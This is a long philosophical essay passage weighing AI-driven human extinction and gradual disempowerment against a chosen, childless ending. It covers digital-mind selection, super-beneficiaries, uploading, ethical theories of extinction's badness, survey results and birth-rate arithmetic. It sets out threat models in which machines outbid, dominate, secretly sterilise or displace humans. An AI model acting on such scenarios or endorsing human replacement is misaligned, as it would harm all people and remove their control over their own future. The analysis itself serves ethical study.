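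But the aristocrats were not wiped out. Many stayed rich, and their descendants enjoyed medicine and comforts that no duke could have bought in 1750. A similar loss of relative power would lead to human extinction only if machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford to live. Factory owners never posed that threat to the aristocrats, because a few thousand industrialists can use only so much land and food. Demand from machines that can multiply indefinitely might have no such limit. Kulveit and colleagues report that the AI researcher Andrew Critch sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control and die out as a result, with the last deaths most probably between 2040 and 2050, but this is one person's judgement and not the output of a tested model.

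Norway grew rich on oil but remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the oil arrived and kept taxing its citizens' work. People might therefore keep more influence if they settle the rules while machines still depend on people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume that technology keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power, but a slump in consumer spending or a political revolt could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may own, and AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process as a whole.

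### Whether a gentle start could last

Suppose people did settle good rules in time. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a world where almost everything goes well at first. The early machines are fairly kind, defences stop any one system from seizing control, and an agreement with something like property rights sets the Earth aside for humans. The essay still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 unrealistically long.

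Digital minds can copy and modify themselves, so they would be subject to a kind of natural selection. If even a few want to take as much as they can, they will make more copies than the contented ones, and minds like them will make up more of later populations. They can expand without taking from anyone while the solar system has spare matter, but once it runs out, they will have a reason to take the Earth. Because digital minds run so fast, changes that would take human societies thousands of years could happen in a few decades.

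The author compares this to playing *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an inhabited planet. The author tried hard not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil in sight was in the middle of one of their colonies, and clearing them out would have been much easier. The author eventually found oil elsewhere, so the story illustrates the temptation to displace the creatures better than it illustrates actual displacement.

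Selection needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. Living things vary because they copy their genes imperfectly, whereas a digital mind could copy its goals exactly and check the copy for errors. Machines that valued peace could also police those that did not. The author agrees that superintelligent beings would probably see the danger and could agree to prevent it, but thinks they would have to do so before the greedy ones became too strong. The author is very uncertain about all of this. The argument is a good reason to build lasting safeguards before handing over power, but not to choose an assisted extinction instead, because that would take about a century and, if the forecast is right, the machines would turn on the last generation before then.

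### Sharing with minds that gain more from everything

Another objection to coexistence is the moral one that even if machines could leave us a share of resources, they might make better use of it. Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might think thousands of times faster than we do and so fit centuries of experience into a year. Its designers might give it pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. It might also need much less energy. If the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

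Ordinary principles of fairness would then work against humans. If everyone received an equal basic income, digital minds could multiply until each share was too small for a human to live on. If everyone had an equal vote, they could outvote us on everything, including who owns what. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not separate minds that each gain more than a human could from minds that merely outnumber us. A limit on copying would address the numbers, but not a single mind that gains a thousand times as much as a person from the same energy. Shulman and Bostrom think a limit on copying could be fair, since people would surely regulate human reproduction too if anyone could make a baby every few minutes out of garden waste.

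"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" says that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to give everything to super-beneficiaries (digital minds that gain far more well-being from resources than humans do) once they exist, and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. The paper then compares three ways of dividing the world's resources: everything to humans, everything to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should find the third option about 99.99% as good as the second. Ordinary humans might find the third at least 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world's total resources so much larger.

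The utilitarian figure follows if digital minds produce value in proportion to their resources, so that *R* units of resources produce *kR* units of value. If humans keep 0.01% of the resources, the digital minds produce 0.9999*kR*, a loss of 0.01%. The world as a whole loses less than that, unless human lives are bad on balance. The result hardly changes if value isn't proportional to resources. The digital minds would lose about 0.02% if value rose with the square of resources, and about 0.005% if it rose with the square root.

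How much 0.01% would give people depends on how far the machines have spread. A 0.01% share of the sun's output would be about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the machines never left the Earth, people would have 0.01% of its land, an area roughly the size of Northern Ireland, which could support a small human population but not eight billion people. The compromise is therefore comfortable only if the machines expand into space, or leave humans much more than 0.01% until they do.

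Anyone who holds that humanity must end so that better successors can flourish therefore needs a further reason. A strict maximiser could say that 0.01% of an astronomical total is still an enormous number of happy lives, more than any human population is worth. But leaving humans that share would raise the expected total if it lowered the risk of a ruinous war by slightly more than 0.01 percentage points, and it could do so because people who expect to keep a future have less reason to fight. It would also guard against the possibility that machines have no experiences at all. A better reply would be that the arrangement would not last. Shulman and Bostrom call this the greater challenge, and suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the agreement and pass that wish on to the minds they design. They recognise that people might object to building minds that are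 bound to consent, as they might to engineering a child to be loyal. But someone has to choose a digital mind's preferences anyway, and choosing respect for its makers seems no worse than choosing something else.

### Becoming the machines

Merger would solve the problem differently, by leaving no separate human side to protect. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made an early case for it in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He expected conflict if two species both wanted to dominate the planet, and thought a merger was probably our best hope. He used the word broadly, to cover both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot, and thought phones and social media had already begun the process. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he made a more modest prediction, that many people would live much as they do now and some would choose to "plug in" through a fast link between brain and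 computer.

A person with a brain implant is still a living human being, and so are her children. Uploading is harder to classify. The scan needed to copy someone's brain might destroy it. If a person survives wherever her memories, character and plans continue, she would then survive as the upload, but if a person is a living organism, she would die and something else would take over her memories. If the scan left the brain unharmed, the original would still be alive and would probably not agree to die just because a copy existed. A reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says that such a copy would be more like a twin brother than himself. Shulman and Bostrom leave it open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice.

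Experiments might never settle whether a person survives uploading, because the upload would remember going to sleep in the scanner and would sincerely report having survived either way. If everyone uploaded and the organism view was right, every human would have died, and the uploads would wrongly believe they had survived. People could lower the stakes by uploading only when they were about to die anyway. But even if every person did survive, universal uploading would still make humanity biologically extinct. That might be good enough for someone who mainly wants to go on living, but it would not be for someone who values human bodies and births.

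Merged people would also have to keep up with machines that have no human part. Suppose a machine works 1,000 times as fast as a brain, and a merged person leaves 99% of a job to their machine part. If the job would take an unaided person 100 hours, the brain's share takes an hour and the machine part's share about six minutes. A machine working alone would finish the whole job in six minutes, about one-eleventh of the time. The merged person can close the gap only by leaving less and less of the work to the brain. Unless the brain contributes something that machines cannot match, a competitor would do better without it.

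Uploaded people could think faster than a biological brain allows, but they would still have to compete. Kulveit and colleagues recount Hanson's prediction that an economy of uploads would consist mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Almost everyone else would have no place in it, and even those few might lose out to minds designed from scratch for the work. Uploads could edit themselves to stay competitive, but they would gradually give up what they had uploaded to preserve.

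Some people would also refuse to merge. If machines or merged people then took what those who refused needed to live, the merger would have displaced them by force, and those who joined out of fear would hardly have chosen freely. Preventing this would require laws that stopped faster minds from taking everything. Merged people would need the same laws to protect them from even faster machines, and if such laws worked, people could rely on them without merging.

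## Why extinction is bad and whether the manner matters

If laws, trade and mergers protected humanity for a while and then failed, the argument from weakness would rest on its fifth premise, that an ending humans accept is less bad than one machines impose. Whether that premise is true depends on what makes extinction bad. A gentle enough ending would avoid any harm that lies in how people die, but not any harm that lies in there being no more people.

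Two cases help to test whether the manner of extinction matters. The same machines inherit the Earth in both. In the first, everyone freely chooses to stop having children, and machines care for the last generations. In the second, machines kill all eight billion people within a week.

### Torres's framework

Torres starts from the consensus view that extinction is bad at least to the extent that it makes people suffer or kills them early against their will. The massacre is therefore very bad, while the childless ending isn't bad in this respect if the last people live well.

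People who agree that going extinct can be bad can still disagree about whether being extinct matters too. Those with an equivalence view think extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. Those with a further-loss view think being extinct adds a loss of its own. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than carrying on.

Torres illustrates the disagreement with a graph of how bad a catastrophe is against how many people it kills. The line rises until everyone is dead. On an equivalence view it then goes flat, because nobody remains to suffer from humanity's absence. On a further-loss view it jumps, because the last deaths also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do. On a pro-extinctionist view it drops. Torres mostly favours the equivalence view but has some sympathy with the other two.

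### If only the process matters

On an equivalence view, extinction raises no moral question of its own. The massacre is the worst possible catastrophe because it has the most victims, and one could explain everything bad about it without using the word "extinction". Torres thinks people underestimate such catastrophes because they can't emotionally grasp large numbers. The difference between three and four murders seems much bigger than the difference between 1,984,723 and 1,984,724 war deaths, though each difference is one death.

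The philosopher Jan Narveson, however, gives one reason to find nothing bad in the childless ending. Some utilitarians hold that people should bring about as much happiness as possible, which seems to imply that they should have children whenever the children would be happy. *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (Narveson 1967) argues that the classical utilitarians, Bentham and Mill, meant something else. Decades later, Narveson said the paper's main point was that utilitarianism requires "making people happy" but not "making happy people".

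His view is person-affecting, meaning that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. If a couple have a child who lives in agony, their decision was bad for that child. If they decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody misses out, because that child never exists. Concern for the child can therefore create a duty not to have it, but never a duty to have it. The same reasoning applies if everyone decides against having children, however many happy children are never born.

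Narveson counts a possible child's misery against creating it but doesn't count its happiness in favour. He can reply that a miserable child would exist to complain, while a happy child who was never created would not. A drawback of this reply is that it implies that passing up a million years of wonderful lives would be no loss to the people who would have lived them. His argument also concerns only the welfare of new generations, so a childless ending could still be bad for old people if it left them without food or nurses.

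Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion through contractualism, a theory about right and wrong rather than good and bad. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that only the last two count for a contractualist, because an objection has to come from some person's own standpoint, and people who never exist have no standpoint. Civilisation's absence from the universe might be sad, but it would not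 in itself burden anyone in particular.

Someone who longs for humanity to continue might object to a principle that lets people remain childless even if the species dies out as a result. But people who don't want children would have a much stronger objection to the opposite principle, which would force them to have children. In a passage that Torres quotes, Finneron-Burns says that nobody could reject a principle permitting extinction if it had no "involuntary negative impacts on current people's interests". A principle that lets machines kill people to make room for themselves fails because every victim could reject it.

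Her condition would rule out a childless ending that left the neighbours of a willing majority lonely or without care, unless those neighbours had agreed to this or their objection was too weak to justify rejecting the principle. It therefore supports the ideal case much better than any ending people are likely to bring about.

Beard and Kaczmarek challenge an earlier step in the argument, contending that nothing in contractualism itself prevents possible people from having a claim to exist. If so, unborn generations might be able to reject a principle that permits extinction through childlessness. But a strong claim to exist would also count against every couple who stop at two children, and a weak one could hardly outweigh a living person's objection to having a child she doesn't want. The large number of unborn people wouldn't help much either, because Scanlon's test usually compares individuals'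 objections one at a time instead of adding them up.

Torres describes a third ending that poses a harder problem for equivalence views, in which a superintelligence kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus think death can't harm the person who dies, since she no longer exists to be harmed. An equivalence theorist who agreed would find little to regret in this ending. That seems a better reason to reject Epicurus's view of death than to consider the killing acceptable.

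### If being extinct is a loss of its own

The best-known argument that extinction involves a further loss comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second. In a population of eight billion, the second outcome would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million alive. Killing those survivors too would add only about 1% to the death toll, but it would prevent them from rebuilding and starting a line of descendants that might last millions of years.

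Mogensen (2023) argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that death alone can't explain why extinction would be so terrible. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many horribly and early, but other people will outlive them.

Extinction could prevent an enormous number of future lives. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years with a constant population and a lifespan of a century. Others imagine at least 10⁵⁸ digital people in computers spread across the universe, though that figure depends on much bolder assumptions. Many who make such estimates accept the total view, on which one world is better than another if it contains more value overall. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage concluded in 2013 that the worst thing about extinction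 would be the absence of future generations, not the billions of painful deaths.

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's view contradicts Narveson's verdict on the childless ending. Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Someone who agrees with him can still prefer the childless ending to the massacre because it spares the living from violence, even though it does nothing for those who would have come after them.

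How much the manner of extinction matters depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. Suppose that the population would have stayed constant, that every year of life is equally good, and that the average person alive today has another 40 years to live. If humanity would have lasted *T* more years, a childless ending saves a share of 40/*T* of the human life that a massacre now would destroy, because today's people live out their remaining years. For Sagan's ten million years, that share is 0.0004%. It rises to 4% for 1,000 years and 40% for 100. This calculation leaves out the terror and pain of a massacre, which a childless ending also avoids.

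People who accept the argument from weakness may reply that humanity doesn't have ten million years to lose. Mogensen discusses a related puzzle about a young woman who steps in front of a bus and dies. If she had narrowly survived, she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later. Compared with that alternative, she lost only a few weeks of life, yet she seems to have lost decades. Someone could likewise claim that extinction is never a great loss, because whatever caused it would otherwise have struck slightly later.

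That way of counting is misleading about how much humanity could have had, but a person choosing between real options has to ask what would happen otherwise. If machines were certain to kill everyone in 50 years, a decision to stop having children now would prevent at most 50 years of new lives, all of which would end violently. But if humanity had a 1% chance of surviving for ten million years, the same decision would give up 100,000 years on average. Anyone who values the future as Sidgwick did therefore needs to be extremely sure of the forecast before recommending that people stop having children.

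Extinction would involve losses beyond the number of lives. Some philosophers point to unfinished projects that take many generations, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. In 1971, I. F. Clarke listed world peace and universal prosperity among humanity's unfinished business. Hans Jonas was concerned instead with moral responsibility. He thought humans were the only known creatures able to take moral responsibility for their actions, and called them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". In his view, morality would disappear with us, so we must not act in ways that destroy the possibility of morally responsible life in future. Ending humanity by having no children would destroy that possibility as completely as a massacre would.

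Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. Human extinction would end singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. Günther Anders thought the dead would suffer a "second death", because nobody would remain to remember them.

A worthy successor could reduce these losses. If the machines that replaced us were as numerous as future humans would have been, and their lives were as good, then on the total view there would be no loss after the last human death. Machines might also finish our science and remember our dead. If they could be morally responsible, they might even preserve what mattered to Jonas. They could do much less about the losses in Scheffler's examples, because their scientific achievements wouldn't replace meals with family.

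Mogensen makes a similar point about deciding who counts as human. Someone who wants to conserve what is valuable about people today will look for successors with similar minds and bodies, while someone who cares most about the values that guide the future might accept very strange descendants, as long as their values changed for good reasons.

None of this favours the childless ending over a massacre, because the same successor would reduce the loss just as much in either case. If the machines had far better lives than people, the total view could even rank the massacre above human survival. Anyone who finds that conclusion monstrous needs an objection to the killing that holds however good the results are.

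### If being extinct would be better

Pro-extinctionists also give different reasons. The nineteenth-century pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer thought life was an endless cycle of need and boredom, although he never explicitly advocated extinction. Others point to how much suffering there happens to be, including that of the roughly 735 million people Torres counts as malnourished. Some environmentalists think other living things would be better off without us.

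Benatar's argument that a world with no people would be better than ours relies on a claimed difference between pleasure and pain. When a person exists, her pleasures are good and her pains are bad. If she never exists, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it. On this view, never existing has an advantage and no drawback, while every actual life contains something bad.

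The argument depends on treating the two absences differently. One might ask why the absence of pleasure can't be bad with nobody to miss it, if the absence of pain can be good with nobody to enjoy it. Treating both absences as neutral would remove the advantage of nonexistence. Late in life, Parfit also asked whether human history would turn out to be worthwhile. He leaned towards yes, but only because our descendants "might" make the future very good.

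Even on Benatar's view, the massacre would be wrong. He accepts only a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children. This is consistent, because a life that wasn't worth starting can still be worth continuing. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", also rejects methods that cause suffering or cut lives short. The Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group, advocates killing everyone, but Torres knows of very few others who agree.

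When people are willing to stop having children, a pro-extinctionist has no reason to want force. Force would cause extinction roughly a century sooner, but only by ending existing lives early, since no new ones would begin in that century. The case is harder when a population insists on having children. Roberts (2025) explains in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that if people ought to do whatever has the better outcome, then antinatalism makes extinction obligatory and survival wrong. Someone who believed that, and thought each birth did great harm, might conclude that one massacre was less bad than millions of years of births. To reject the massacre anyway, a pro-extinctionist has to hold that it is wrong to do certain things to people even for a better outcome.

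Machine successors also create a problem for pro-extinctionists, because an argument for ending humanity is not automatically an argument for replacing it with machines. Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life, not just no more people. If the machines were conscious, both a graceful extinction and a forced one would replace one population of sufferers with another. If the machines covered the land with solar panels and server halls, environmentalists would also have little reason to welcome human extinction.

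| View | Childless ending | Machines kill everyone | What the gentle manner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad, if everyone chooses freely and the last people live well | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | It removes all of the harm |
| Further-loss, without a worthy successor | Very bad, because humanity loses its future | Worse still, because the killing adds to that loss | It spares the living but saves no later generations |
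| Further-loss, with a worthy successor | A smaller loss, or on some versions a gain | The killing is terrible, but the later loss shrinks equally | It spares the living |
| Pro-extinctionist, in its usual form | Better than continuing, if the successors don't recreate the problem | A terrible way to reach a better state | It makes the ending permissible |

### What members of the public think

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the last 1%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe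 and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Schubert and colleagues counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

They randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain to one of five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 people in the United States. Most participants gave the expected ranking, and the percentages cover only those who did.

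| Version | What the participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| Animals | The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | Nobody dies, but people can no longer have children | 47% | 29% |
| Long-term reminder | The catastrophe kills people, and the text asks readers to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
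| Utopia | The catastrophe kills people, but any surviving humanity goes on to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit's prediction was correct for the plain question. But people were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the scenario involved no human deaths, or when the text drew attention to the future. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. This explanation fits the results, although some participants may have considered the future and cared more about the people who would die.

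The sterilisation version comes closest to a graceful extinction, and its results are mixed. The share who found extinction uniquely bad doubled in Britain, but the smaller American increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This version also describes a disaster that sterilises people without their consent, which would distress many of them. How people would judge an ending that everyone had chosen is still unknown.

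The utopia version produced the largest change, which suggests that many people's judgments depend on how good the future would be. Oxford students showed the same pattern, with 37% finding extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, large majorities found extinction uniquely bad in both versions (86% and 95%).

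Schubert and colleagues earlier asked 183 Americans about extinction, and 78% considered it bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found somewhat smaller majorities of 66% to 70% in two American samples and a Chinese one. Between 7% and 9% called extinction good, and the rest called it neither. Participants in one American sample thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one but on average considered both bad, which is roughly what a further-loss theorist would say. The 2026 studies support the finding that most people think extinction is bad, but they didn't repeat the comparison between killing 80% and killing everyone, so they don't test whether people consider it uniquely bad.

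People may also care about humanity's continuation independently of the total number of good lives. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues) describes a study in which participants preferred a small population that lasted a very long time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner. Someone with this preference would lose a great deal in a graceful extinction, and might gain a great deal if machines left room for even a few million people.

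### The wrong of force

The catastrophes in these experiments simply happened, whereas a forcible displacement is something done to people. Torres concentrates on whether extinction would be good or bad, and Mogensen sets aside questions of right and wrong that go beyond comparing outcomes, which leaves out part of what is objectionable about force.

Suppose a woman plans to give her savings to a hospital tomorrow, but a thief takes the money tonight and gives it to the same hospital. The thief has wronged her by taking the decision from her, even though she and the hospital are otherwise no worse off.

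The same thing could happen in a childless ending. Suppose everyone has decided to have no more children, but the machines don't trust them to keep to it and secretly sterilise them all. Nobody suffers or dies early, and the last person dies on the same day as they would have anyway. The consensus view implies that nothing bad has happened. Further-loss views imply the same, because humanity loses no future it would otherwise have had. Yet the machines have violated every person's right to control her own body. Contractualism can explain this better than a theory based only on welfare, since people could reasonably reject a principle that allows others to secretly interfere with their bodies.

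Domination is a different kind of wrong that doesn't require interference. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but she lives well only because he lets her. Many political philosophers think she is still unfree. Machines that could seize everyone's food at any time would have a similar power over people, even if they never used it. The last generations in an assisted extinction might therefore suffer no violence and still be dominated, unless they kept some way to refuse what the machines did to them.

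Force can also humiliate people. If machines cleared a city as a builder clears weeds, they would treat its inhabitants' wishes as worthless. Making people thank the machines for the little land they had left would humiliate them further, though it would kill no one. This humiliation can matter even if the machines later build a magnificent civilisation there.

Some machines might be unable to commit such wrongs. An asteroid that kills everyone wrongs nobody, because it can't understand reasons or act on them. An AI that pursues a goal without any grasp of morality might be more like the asteroid than like a murderer. People would have just as much reason to fear it, but the wrongdoers might be the companies and governments that built it, because they exposed everyone else to the danger.

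A freely chosen ending avoids the wrong of force, which counts in favour of premise 5. But that wrong is separate from how much people lose by ending. If the woman burned her savings to keep them from the thief, nobody would have robbed her, but neither she nor the hospital would have the money.

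## What a voluntary extinction would require

A freely chosen extinction would avoid the wrong of force, but only if people could carry it out. Each generation would have to have fewer children than needed to replace itself, until nobody was left. The last people would need lives worth living. Somebody would also need the right to make this choice for eight billion people, including children.

### How long it would take

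Suppose women everywhere averaged one child each. A population stays the same size at about 2.1 children per woman, just over two because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. At one child each, every generation would be about 48% (1/2.1) the size of its parents' generation. After *n* generations, 8 billion people would shrink to 8 billion ÷ 2.1ⁿ, which first falls below 10,000 at the nineteenth generation. At 30 years per generation, that takes about 570 years.

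| Average children per woman | Generations until fewer than 10,000 people remain | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41 | About 1,230 |
| 1 | 19 | About 570 |
| 0.7 | 13 | About 390 |
| 0 | No further generations | About 120, until the last death |

These figures are calculated as if each generation replaced its parents all at once. Generations actually overlap, so the decline would start more slowly. Such low birth rates are possible. South Korea's fell below one child per woman in 2018, though not as an attempt at extinction.

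The greater difficulty is that some people would refuse. If one million people and their descendants averaged three children each while everyone else averaged one, the group would grow by a factor of 3/2.1, or about 1.43, in each generation. After nine generations it would have about 25 million members and outnumber everyone else. By the nineteenth, when the rest of humanity had fallen below 10,000, the group would have grown to about 880 million, roughly a ninth of the present human population.

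Some children of large families don't want large families themselves. If each couple in a group had three children, and 30% of each generation left and took up the majority's habits, 2.1 children per couple would remain, which would only keep the group's size steady. Some communities lose that many of their young people, but others don't. The Amish of North America have large families, keep most of their children in the community, and have doubled in number about every twenty years.

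A complete stop to births would be quicker, but it would need even wider agreement. If 99.99% of people had no children, the other 0.01% would number 800,000. Torres reports estimates of the smallest viable human population that range from 150 to 40,000. Fewer than one person in 200,000 could refuse if the dissenters were to stay below 40,000, and fewer than about one in 53 million if they were to stay below 150. These thresholds are rough, because many dissenters would be too old to have children and others might never find each other.

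The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has tried persuasion since 1991. Its founder, Les Knight, asks people to have no more children, mainly for the sake of other living things. He believes that humans have far outgrown what the Earth can support, are driving other species extinct, and could slip back even if they learned to live more gently. Mogensen mentions similar thoughts from the philosophers Paul Taylor, who remarked that the rest of the living world would probably greet our extinction with "Good riddance!", and Todd May, who thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable because humans torment so many animals.

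Knight's movement is a loose network without a membership list. Its mailing list had just under 400 subscribers in 1995 and 230 in 2001, though Knight counts everyone who shares his view as a member and puts their number in the millions. Some who call themselves members want only a smaller population. Knight admits that the movement will probably fail. Journalists who find his logic hard to fault usually object that the desire for children is too strong. He replies that people naturally want sex but learn from their culture to want children. He may be right, but a culture that persuaded almost everyone to stop having children would still leave enough people to rebuild the population.

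A government or the machines could sterilise people who refused to take part, but that would be forcible displacement rather than a graceful extinction. Knight rejects compulsory population control and doubts that it would work for long, because humanity has recovered from wars, famines and epidemics. Milder pressure, such as refusing housing to families with children, would be less cruel but also less effective. A graceful extinction would therefore be slow and would need nearly everyone to agree.

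### What the last people would lose

Even if nearly everyone agreed to it, extinction would affect people long before the last death. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, compares a generation that learns it will be the last to people who planned to have children and then discover that they can't. Much of what people work for, such as a movement for justice or a school of painting, succeeds fully only if others continue it later. If no one will, the people who gave their lives to it have achieved less than they hoped.

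In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that the prospect of extinction would damage people's lives even if they didn't live to see it. By "the afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after we die. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks few people would be indifferent and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher may happily work towards a cure she expects to arrive after her death, but she would see little point in the work if no patients would be alive to benefit.

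The asteroid kills people's families and friends, which could explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile and nobody dies early. People sink into apathy and lose their pleasure in books, food and even sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become detached from them. He concludes that, in some respects, the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because we carry on calmly even though we know that everyone now alive will die.

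He makes exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would still matter, though friends who had lost interest in everything else might have less to share. People might also still play games, because moving a piece around a board never had a purpose outside the game.

This is a conjecture supported by a novel and by Scheffler's sense of how he and others would react, and it concerns a disaster that nobody chose. People who had decided to end the species might take pride in doing it well, as Knight expects the last humans to. Scheffler considers a related objection, that the misery in the novel comes from disappointed expectations and people who grew up knowing they were the last would be used to the idea. He finds this hard to believe, and thinks they might lack confidence in their activities from the start. The question is open because nobody has been in that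 position, but pride in the decision would come most easily to the people who made it, and under the one-child plan nearly all the later generations would inherit it.

Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book for Boston Review, challenges the claim that strangers matter more to us than our own survival. He points out that nobody could value anything without the Big Bang, but it would be absurd to infer that the Big Bang matters more to us than the people we love. He also explains our calm about everyone's eventual death differently. We have always loved particular people as mortals, but we don't think of the species as having a natural lifespan.

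These objections weaken Scheffler's comparison, though people could still become deeply demoralised. But Johnston suggests that each of us might need humanity to last only a few generations after we die. If so, people who began a 570-year decline today could enjoy their lives much as before, and the loss would fall on descendants centuries later who had no part in the decision.

Johnston adds that survival alone might not be enough. He thinks a future as "fully pacified fodder for the hungry aliens" would do little to make our present efforts worthwhile. The same would be true of a future as the machines' livestock or pets. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a reason to want descendants who can run their own lives and continue what others began, but much less reason to prefer having a few survivors kept by machines over a graceful extinction.

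### Handfield's good exit

In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield agrees that the last generations would suffer a serious loss, but argues that humanity should eventually choose to end anyway. He starts from the fact that no species can live forever, because the stars will burn out and leave too little energy for life. The alternative to extinction now is always extinction later, so anyone who argues against extinction has to show why later would be better.

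Famine and war during a collapse give us a reason to spare people famine and war, whether or not those people are the last, so they don't show that extinction itself is bad. The last generation's frustrated projects are a better reason to avoid extinction, and Handfield thinks they are the most powerful one. Lenman points out that every possible history contains a last generation that suffers this loss, and concludes that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when that happens. But each generation that might be the last would benefit from having successors, and the successors who then become the last have no matching complaint, because otherwise they would never have existed. Considered this way, one more generation always looks like an improvement.

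Handfield calls such reasons partial because they have special force for the generation whose projects are at stake, although he grants that any kind observer would give them some weight. He then looks for impartial reasons to prolong the species and finds most of them weak:

- **A longer history.** Handfield compares a population the size of New York's that dies out quickly with one the size of Swindon's that lasts far longer. Both contain the same number of equally good lives, and he sees no reason to prefer either. Lenman likewise denies that a species can die young as a person can, since human history has no natural span to complete.
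- **Higher achievement.** Humanity might reach greater heights if it had more time. But physical limits will stop progress eventually, and a long decline might even spoil the record, as some people think Muhammad Ali's last two fights spoiled his.
- **Great works of art.** If nobody is left to see them, Handfield doubts that keeping the contents of the Uffizi Gallery intact for longer would justify even one painful kick in the shins.
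- **Variety of species.** Humans destroy so much of it that this consideration favours our going.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something better. Handfield accepts that this may count against extinction, but expects stronger reasons to outweigh it.

The remaining impartial reason is that future people could have good lives. Handfield adopts a fairly hopeful view here, on which it is better for a population to exist if everyone in it would live well enough, and better for it not to exist if everyone would live wretchedly enough. He then writes the well-being of generation *i*, in a history of *n* generations, as

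*wᵢ*(*n*) = *pᵢ* + *sᵢ*(*n*).

The first term, *pᵢ*, covers private goods, such as comfort and health, which a generation produces for itself. The second, *sᵢ*(*n*), covers shared goods, which a generation gains when later generations carry on its projects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that our private goods are worth 10 and that having children who continue our work would add 3 for us. Suppose also that these children would live in such pain and hardship that their own private goods were worth −20. We would gain 3 by creating people for whom it would have been better never to exist. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict because the parents have strong reasons of their own to continue, while impartially it would be better to stop. He adds that if creating such children counts as harming them, continuing may be wrong, and extinction therefore compulsory, since many people think we may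 not harm the innocent for our own benefit.

Handfield thinks this conflict is almost certain to arise if humanity lasts long enough. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, any other refuge will fail in time, and eventually every possible future life will be wretched. He expects people then to be slow to recognise this, because their own projects will give them a motive not to.

His conclusion follows for that distant time, but it gives little support to choosing extinction because of machines. The impartial case for extinction requires that all later generations will probably live in misery. Ten or twenty bad generations aren't enough, because better ones might follow. Handfield concludes that even nuclear war and climate change leave a real chance of recovery. A forecast of machine takeover would have to be far more confident and specific, ruling out both recovery and a tolerable life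 for humans under machine rule.

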